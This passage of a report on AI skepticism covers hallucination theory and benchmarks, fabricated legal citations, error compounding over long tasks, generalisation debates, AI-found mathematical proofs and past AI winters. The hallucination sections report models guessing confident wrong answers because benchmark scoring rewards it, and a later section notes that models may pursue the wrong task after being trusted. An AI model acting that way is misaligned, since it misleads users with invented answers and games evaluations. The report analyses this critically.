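Xu and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a mistake whenever f gives a different output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a valid answer, which makes it easy to write a program that never hallucinates. The program could use a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues rule out a machine that answers every possible question correctly, and Kalai and Vempala rule out zero error for a model that stays calibrated.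 Neither result rules out a model that answers the questions it can answer correctly and declines the rest.

### Tests that reward guessing

In practice, models often guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two stages. The first extends the earlier bound to errors in general by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot do the judging well cannot do the writing well either:

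error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration. If a person never appears in the training text, judging whether a given date is their birthday is no better than chance, so the misjudgement rate is about one half. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, the bound for a calibrated model that always names a date is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%.

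The same inequality covers mistakes that a better model would not make. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably counted one D. The mathematics does not depend on predicting one word at a time, so Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that models hallucinate because they are "merely autocomplete".

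The second stage explains why further training has not removed the guesses. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, and 70 on average if it guesses. Developers compete on these scores, so they end up selecting models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for answering "I don't know". People who rate answers during training may add to the problem, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues.

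Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring on the main tests instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. The instructions would state a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. The bluffer in the example would gain 70 points for its right answers and lose 270 for its 30 wrong ones, finishing at −200, while the honest model would still have 60.

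Three of the four people behind this account worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a developer. But the account also predicts that if guessing is mostly a habit that scoring rewards, some developers should be able to train much of it away without removing much of their models' knowledge.

### How often leading models guess

The best current test of that prediction is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The present version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software, and models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

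incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give a right one. This is very different from how often it is wrong overall. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 9 wrong and declines one has a hallucination rate of 9 out of 10, or 90%, although it gets only 9% of the questions wrong. A model that knows less, and gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 64, has a rate of 16 out of 80, or 20%, even though it gives more wrong answers than the first.

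The leading models' hallucination rates differed widely in fall 2026. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November) and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October), both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest of any model, 4%.

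The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and the two figures together give a rough error rate. Claude Opus 5.5 (net score 48) got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon (net score 54) got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most knowledgeable model listed, got 68% right and about 22% wrong, so when it did not get a question right, it had guessed instead of declining to answer about two-thirds of the time. A model that knows more evidently does not always make fewer wrong guesses, and Google's models show that a developer can keep such guesses low while the model still answers more than half of some very hard questions correctly.

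These rates have fallen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best model at the time, had the top score and a hallucination rate of 88%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in between and warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

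Incentives have started to change as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10 of the 100 points in the firm's overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5. A model that knows half the answers and declines to answer the rest would earn 10 of those 15 points. If it guessed at the rest and got a fifth of them right, it would earn 6. Nobody has shown that this scoring caused the improvement, but Kalai and colleagues would expect the improvement.

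Users still have trouble spotting the guesses that remain. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference too small to be much use. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When models answered questions that left out a necessary detail, such as which person or place the user meant, they pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 cases. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of a model's uncertainty in its internal activations, so at least some of the information seems to be present in the model without reaching the reader.

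### Invented cases in court

Court records show what happens when busy people rely on AI models outside the exam conditions of a benchmark. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that somebody had relied on material made up by an AI system, usually citations of cases that do not exist. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that analysed the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of about 712 at the end of 2025, and heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* gave more than 1,300 in April 2026.

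The number of recorded cases thus tripled in under ten months, while new models were hallucinating less. More lawyers were using AI, and judges were probably getting better at catching fake citations, so the count is a poor measure of any model's error rate. The true number is also larger, because Charlotin leaves out fake citations that no court noticed or wrote about, according to his statement quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The count does show that harm can grow while the technology improves, because more people rely on it.

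The theorems also do not require this kind of error. Many court cases, like books and articles, appear repeatedly in the training text because later decisions cite earlier ones. A lawyer or a program can look up a citation in minutes. Connecting a model to a legal database helps but has not fully solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools with this feature still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A retrieved case can be real and still not support the argument, and checking that takes more than a lookup.

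### Errors over a hundred steps

LeCun's best-known argument concerns long outputs. Let e be the probability that any one step takes the model outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of n steps is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, a model completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Developers can reduce the error rate per step, e, but on this argument they only postpone the failure. With e at 0.1%, the success rate falls to 37% after 1,000 steps instead of 100.

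The algebra is correct, and the argument explains well why early agents went off track and never recovered. Its weakness is in the assumptions. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might drift back towards the truth, since most of its training text is truthful. Miranda (2026) treats this as a question for experiment in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. If a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits the data better, then LeCun's formula describes real systems poorly.

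Suppose that a model goes off track with a probability of 1% at each step, as before, but that once off track it has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. The probability that it is on track then levels off at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), about 95%, and stays there whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. Models that reason at length do go back and correct themselves. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant argued against LeCun that if a model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and end up with the right one, the chance of error can go down as well as up. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't prove that models catch enough of them.

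Outside checks can also reduce errors. If a test after every step catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes the step, the effective error rate drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. A check at the end can raise the success rate even further. A model that succeeds in 37% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 99% of the time, and a reliable test will identify the attempt that worked. Programmers have such tests for much of their code, and mathematicians have proof checkers. This largely explains why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software, the two fields that LeCun exempts from his criticism, and why the evaluation group METR keeps finding that models can finish longer software tasks.

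The argument still partly holds for tasks where mistakes are hard to detect or undo. No program can check whether a business strategy is wise or whether a summary left out an important paragraph. A second model can review the first one's work, but if the two learned from similar data, they may miss the same errors, and then the check catches far fewer than nine errors in ten. Some mistakes also cannot be undone, such as sending a wrong payment or deleting the only copy of a file. For a long, unsupervised task made up of steps like these, 99% reliability per step is poor.

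### Whether unreliable AI is safer AI

Total skeptics find this reassuring, because a machine that goes wrong after a hundred steps cannot carry out a long plan against anybody. The Decoder reports that LeCun thinks danger arises only if systems become autonomous.

Unreliability does protect people from plans that need every step to go right, but it protects them much less from attacks that can be repeated. Somebody breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked and often loses little if it failed, so a method that works one time in fifty may be good enough. Repetition doesn't help the defender in the same way, because one successful attack can be enough to do the damage.

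Errors can also cause harm without an attacker. They harmed clients whose lawyers filed invented cases, and they could do harm on a far larger scale if an army relied on AI to choose its targets. The harm depends on how much people delegate, and people delegate more to systems that usually work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. People would soon stop using a system that failed at most things. A system that succeeds at hard tasks but occasionally pursues the wrong one is more dangerous, because its users may already have given it their passwords and stopped checking its work.

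## The claim that models cannot go beyond their training data

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems like the ones in their training data and badly on others. If true, this would limit AI more than any of the skeptics' other claims about performance. A model that could only recombine what people have already written might pass exams, but it could not do the work of scientists or engineers, who regularly face problems that nobody has solved.

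### The network that could not copy odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus made his case with networks small enough to understand completely. He trained one to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When given 1111, the network answered 1110. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 guesses that the rule is to repeat the number, and copies 1111 correctly.

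The cause lies in how training works. In the simplest network of this kind, a weight connects each input digit to each output digit, and after every example the training algorithm changes that weight by

Δw = −η · δ · x

where x is the input digit, δ is the error in the output digit and η sets the size of the step. The last input digit of an even number is always 0, so x is 0 and the weight that should carry a 1 across never changes. Meanwhile the network learns to end every answer with 0, which is right for every example it has seen. More even numbers would not fix this.

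Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a much larger scale. More training data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising. He therefore expects scaling (larger models, more data and more computing power) to bring smaller and smaller improvements, and AGI to need different methods. In the 2025 lecture that R&D World covered, he compared the "scaling laws" AI companies rely on to Moore's law, an observed trend in computer chips that eventually ended. He also cited two disappointing releases, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

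Scaling laws describe diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error L falls with computing power C roughly as L ∝ C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% requires another tenfold increase. Marcus needs the stronger claim that further reductions in error stop bringing useful new abilities.

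It is also hard to say which problems lie outside a model's training data. One strict definition counts a new example as inside only if it is a weighted average of the training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with data as complex as images, this definition puts almost every new example outside, including ones that networks handle well. Marcus must mean something looser, such as problems that need a rule the training examples did not reveal. That looser definition is reasonable, but it makes it easy to decide, once a model has solved a problem, that the problem was inside the training data all along.

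His preferred alternative also poses a problem for the total skeptic. In 2022 he proposed combining networks with symbolic AI, the older tradition of writing out rules by hand. In a November 2026 interview described in Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026), he said that companies have been doing this since late 2023, without admitting it, by surrounding their models with conventional software. Engineers call this software a harness, and it passes information to the model and carries out the model's requests. The harness of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, which the company accidentally published, had more than 500,000 lines of code.

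A harness mostly manages permissions, tools and memory, so it is debatable whether it counts as the symbolic reasoning Marcus had in mind. But if he is right that it does, the different method is already in use, and the failings of pure language models are a poor reason to expect to wait a century.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a report by its panel on the future of AI research, which had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Skeptics often use this result to argue that AGI is far off. Bouchard (2025) mentions it in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, which puts the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%.

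But the survey question was about a method, not about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects a new idea to produce AGI in 2032 could have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who expects it in 2300. The respondents were also judging approaches from early 2025 or before, and no company has relied on scaling alone since then.

Bouchard expects the necessary new method to take much longer than seven years. In the essay's comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that language models were little more than a paper or two in 2018, and seven years later they were passing exams in nearly every subject. Bouchard answered that even a lot of progress in seven years might not be enough to get from a first idea to AGI. That is true, but it is a reason to be uncertain about the date, and a probability below one in a thousand requires a lot of certainty.

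### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, was the experiment skeptics cited most in 2025. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Published exam questions may appear in a model's training data, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move.

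In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, several people and their bodyguards cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be near someone else's bodyguard unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

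On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size neither kind solved any. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Bouchard found it most telling that giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

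Another result fits Marcus's argument even better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had probably seen few of them in training.

Alex Lawsen raised three objections within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The most damaging was that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. He also argued that long solutions did not fit within the limit on a model's output. This is true of the largest puzzles but not of the one with ten discs. At roughly ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, its 1,023 moves take about 10,000 tokens, well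 under the limit of 64,000.

Lawsen's third objection was that models could write a short program that printed the solution for 15 discs. They evidently knew the method but made mistakes when they wrote out the moves themselves. Small errors compound here, as they do in LeCun's argument. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves completes 1,023 moves correctly 36% of the time. At one mistake per hundred moves, it succeeds about once in 30,000 attempts. Accuracy can therefore collapse as a puzzle grows even if the model reasons equally well, though this does not explain why the models wrote out less of their reasoning.

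Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, and the models still went wrong at around eight discs. In River Crossing, once the researchers removed the impossible versions, the models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Apple had therefore found a real weakness in how models from early 2025 followed long procedures. But the River Crossing results, which had seemed to show that models depend on familiar examples, became evidence that they don't.

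### New mathematics in 2026

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, made the boldest version of the claim, writing that after trillions of words of output, no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. In July 2026 a model produced such an idea, which fits in three lines and is enough to refute the claim.

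It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1884. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if a map made of polynomials has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, it can be undone by another polynomial map, so it never sends two points to the same place. Anthropic's model Claude Fable found this counterexample, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) printed as Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced it:

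f = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

g = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

h = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), which anyone can check by hand.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to the complex numbers. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to x is within roughly √x of a simple estimate.

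In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which names one of the new ideas. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used polynomials to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. If a polynomial of degree D is zero at N points with multiplicity m at each (meaning its first m − 1 derivatives are also zero there), then N is at most D/m. A high multiplicity therefore gives a tight limit on the number of points. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for primes. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining about √X of them for a sum of length X, with each lift taking the place of one unit of multiplicity.

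Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), two expert groups confirmed that the whole proof passed, that its final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, and that it relied on no extra assumptions.

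Mathematicians will need much longer to understand it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said it seemed to use "completely different ingredients" from an earlier AI proof of a weaker result. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough.

Other results make it hard to attribute the year's progress to one lucky problem. OpenAI released 706 results on 6 October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The company's announcements that day included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker result that Keating had in mind. The hypothesis is only that no zero has a real part above some limit smaller than 1. A 199-page paper, also written by AI, explains the argument. Keating found in it many ideas that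 mathematicians had considered but never put together, so the proof relies more on combining known ideas than on inventing new ones.

In September OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

### Marcus and LeCun on the proofs

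When OpenAI released its results in October, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure or failure rate. He wrote that the new system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality.

By November he was leaning toward the second view. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but noted that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. It also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

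The point about guidance applies well to the Riemann proof but less well to the other results. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #189*, OpenAI solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in its October release, using an average of three hours of heavy computing per question. Months of human help with each one therefore seem unlikely. The charge of brute force also weakened quickly. Marcus mentioned that the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages, but within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

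The chess comparison also fails for a more basic reason. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts contracts. The mathematician Buckmaster drew the opposite lesson from the same match. According to Scientific American, he called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" and urged his colleagues to discuss seriously where their field should go.

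Marcus's best argument is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lean can pick out a correct proof from thousands of attempts, but medicine and business have no such test. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields, and they have.

LeCun was answering Elon Musk, who had taken the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Other users replied that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving.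 LeCun's examples are a good answer to Musk, because superintelligence has to be better than people in nearly every field, but they do not bear on whether a model can have a new idea.

### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

Outside mathematics, the best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which the group introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the form

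P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs. A horizon of four hours also does not make a model dependable for four hours. If β is 1, that model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to one hour.

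The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If scaling and the newer training methods were reaching their limits, these measurements should be among the first to show it.

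The same METR report contains some of the skeptic's best evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that, like designing tests, has no quick, automatic check.

The time horizon may also exaggerate what models can do in an ordinary job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts built on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Tasks with a clear pass or fail are better defined than most work, which partly involves finding out what somebody wants.

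### Slow feedback in research and in the kitchen

According to Newsroom America, training on checkable tasks is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A model can test thousands of steps in a proof for almost nothing, but testing a new scientific idea can take months.

Models can still speed up research that people direct. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI assistance. The true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published report. Its researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements.

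Feedback is especially hard to get for household robots. A robot practising clearing a table works in real time and breaks some of the plates, and every kitchen is different. It also has no supply of training data comparable to the text on the web. Bouchard illustrates how much practice AI can need with AlphaStar, a program that reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play. A professional who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had 23 years of play. A program can practise a game at high speed on many computers at once, which a robot can't do in a real kitchen, so AI can progress slowly on housework while progressing rapidly on proofs.

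### Success at tasks and general intelligence

Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* essay early in 2026 that AGI already exists. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay confuses success at particular tasks with general intelligence. They want to keep the term's original meaning of flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train their models on questions much like those in the tests.

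They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason. In a more recent study, language models and people often gave news sources the same final reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

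The study of news sources is the more useful example because it identifies a difference that would matter in practice. The pigeon example shows that one skill is weak evidence of general ability, but this argument loses force when a system has many skills, such as writing software and settling the Jacobian conjecture. Some of their economic evidence is also dated. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which he made before the systems of 2026 existed.

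This report defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that AGI in this sense has not arrived. A system that cannot design a useful test or recognize when it has too little evidence does not meet the definition.

The map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture is enough to disprove the claim that models cannot produce anything new. The claim that they cannot generalise reliably is partly true, but the limit is not where Marcus placed it in 1998. Models now solve unfamiliar problems when they can easily check their answers, and are much less dependable when they can't.

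The remaining claim, that present AI is not general, is correct. But it supports total skepticism the least, because it describes the models of December 2026 and does not predict what later models can do. A list of the tasks that were too long for AI in March 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, would have been badly out of date by the end of that year.

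## AI winters, hype cycles and investment bubbles as evidence

The total skeptic also has an argument from history that does not depend on any particular weakness in today's models. Earlier AI booms ended in AI winters, when the money and interest went away. If the present boom ends the same way, the skeptic reasons, AGI must be a very long way off.

### The first winter

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program knew 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its developers expected to have machine translation working within three to five years. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able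 to do any work a person can do.

The US government had funded much of the research on machine translation, and in 1964 it asked a committee of seven scientists, ALPAC, to assess the results. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The government had spent about $20 million by then. ALPAC recommended basic research on language instead, but officials mostly responded by cutting funding.

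In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that no part of AI had made the impact that researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, which a computer checking a million a second can search in a tenth of a second. A fifteen-step problem has 10¹⁵, which would take the same computer about 32 years. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. The government then ended its support for AI at most British universities.

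DARPA, the American military's research agency, was losing patience too. It had hoped for a system that would respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that recognised English only if the speaker said the words in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled the contract, which was worth $3 million a year.

Lighthill and ALPAC were right about the technology of their day. But the combinatorial explosion was just as severe in 1960, when AI was funded generously, and it was still a problem in the early 1980s, when funding recovered. Officials cut funding because the results fell short of the promises, so the size of the cuts reflects the promises as much as the technology.

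### The second winter

Expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules and apply them to new cases, brought funding back to AI. The best known, XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and chose the parts for each computer, saving the company tens of millions of dollars. By 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars on AI.

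The weakness of these systems was that people had to write and maintain every rule. An unforeseen case could produce an absurd answer, and each new rule could conflict with existing ones. A system of 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs that might conflict, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million.

Many companies ran their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988. But ordinary workstations were getting faster and cheaper, and the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. The collapse was a failure of one kind of hardware, since the same programs could run on cheaper computers.

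Governments had made larger promises. In the early 1980s Japan's trade ministry set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason like people. Ten years later the project had not met those goals. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, but new managers at DARPA sharply cut its AI work starting in 1987. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired.

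In 1984, before the downturn, the researcher Roger Schank and others warned at a meeting of the field's main American society that enthusiasm for AI was out of control and that pessimism could spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. The term "AI winter" dates from that meeting.

Research continued through both winters, as Bender has pointed out. In both cases, the next boom grew out of that research. MYCIN, a medical program that became the model for many expert systems, was developed largely during the first winter. Yann LeCun published his early image-reading networks in 1989, and in 1997 the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the LSTM, a network that dominated language processing until the design behind today's chatbots replaced it.

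### Predicting from two cases

The skeptic's induction is that AI has boomed and collapsed twice, so it will collapse again. Two cases can support a prediction, but only a weak one. A standard formula for predicting from a short record is Laplace's rule of succession:

P(next) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number with the outcome in question. The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that every underlying rate was equally likely before any case was observed. Two collapses in two booms give 3/4, or 75%. If the deep learning boom that began in 2012 counts as a third boom that did not collapse, the answer falls to 3/5, or 60%. If it counts as the start of the present boom, the answer stays at 75%. The result depends on how people divide up the history, and they chose these two cases because they already knew the booms had ended badly.

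The cases are also not very alike. In 1973 a single report to one council could end most of a country's AI research. Today the money comes from technology companies, shareholders and lenders in many countries, and the developers have paying customers. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *A Financial AI Apocalypse Is Looming*. A collapse is still possible, because lenders can all lose confidence in the same month, but the causes would be different.

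| | First winter | Second winter | Boom of the 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Searches grew too fast; language was too ambiguous | People had to write every rule | Weak judgement where answers are hard to check |
| Promise | Translation in 3–5 years; any human work in 20 | Computers that converse and reason within ten years | AGI within a few years |
| Who paid | Mostly governments | Governments and large companies | Technology companies, shareholders, lenders and customers |
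| How the money left | Officials cut grants | Hardware sales collapsed, then agencies cut programmes | It was still growing in late 2026 |

The record does support distrust of the dates insiders predict. Simon, the translation researchers and the Japanese planners were experts, and all were far too optimistic. They also needed funding, as the heads of AI companies do now. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) adds the example of Elon Musk, who has predicted nearly every year since about 2018 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year.

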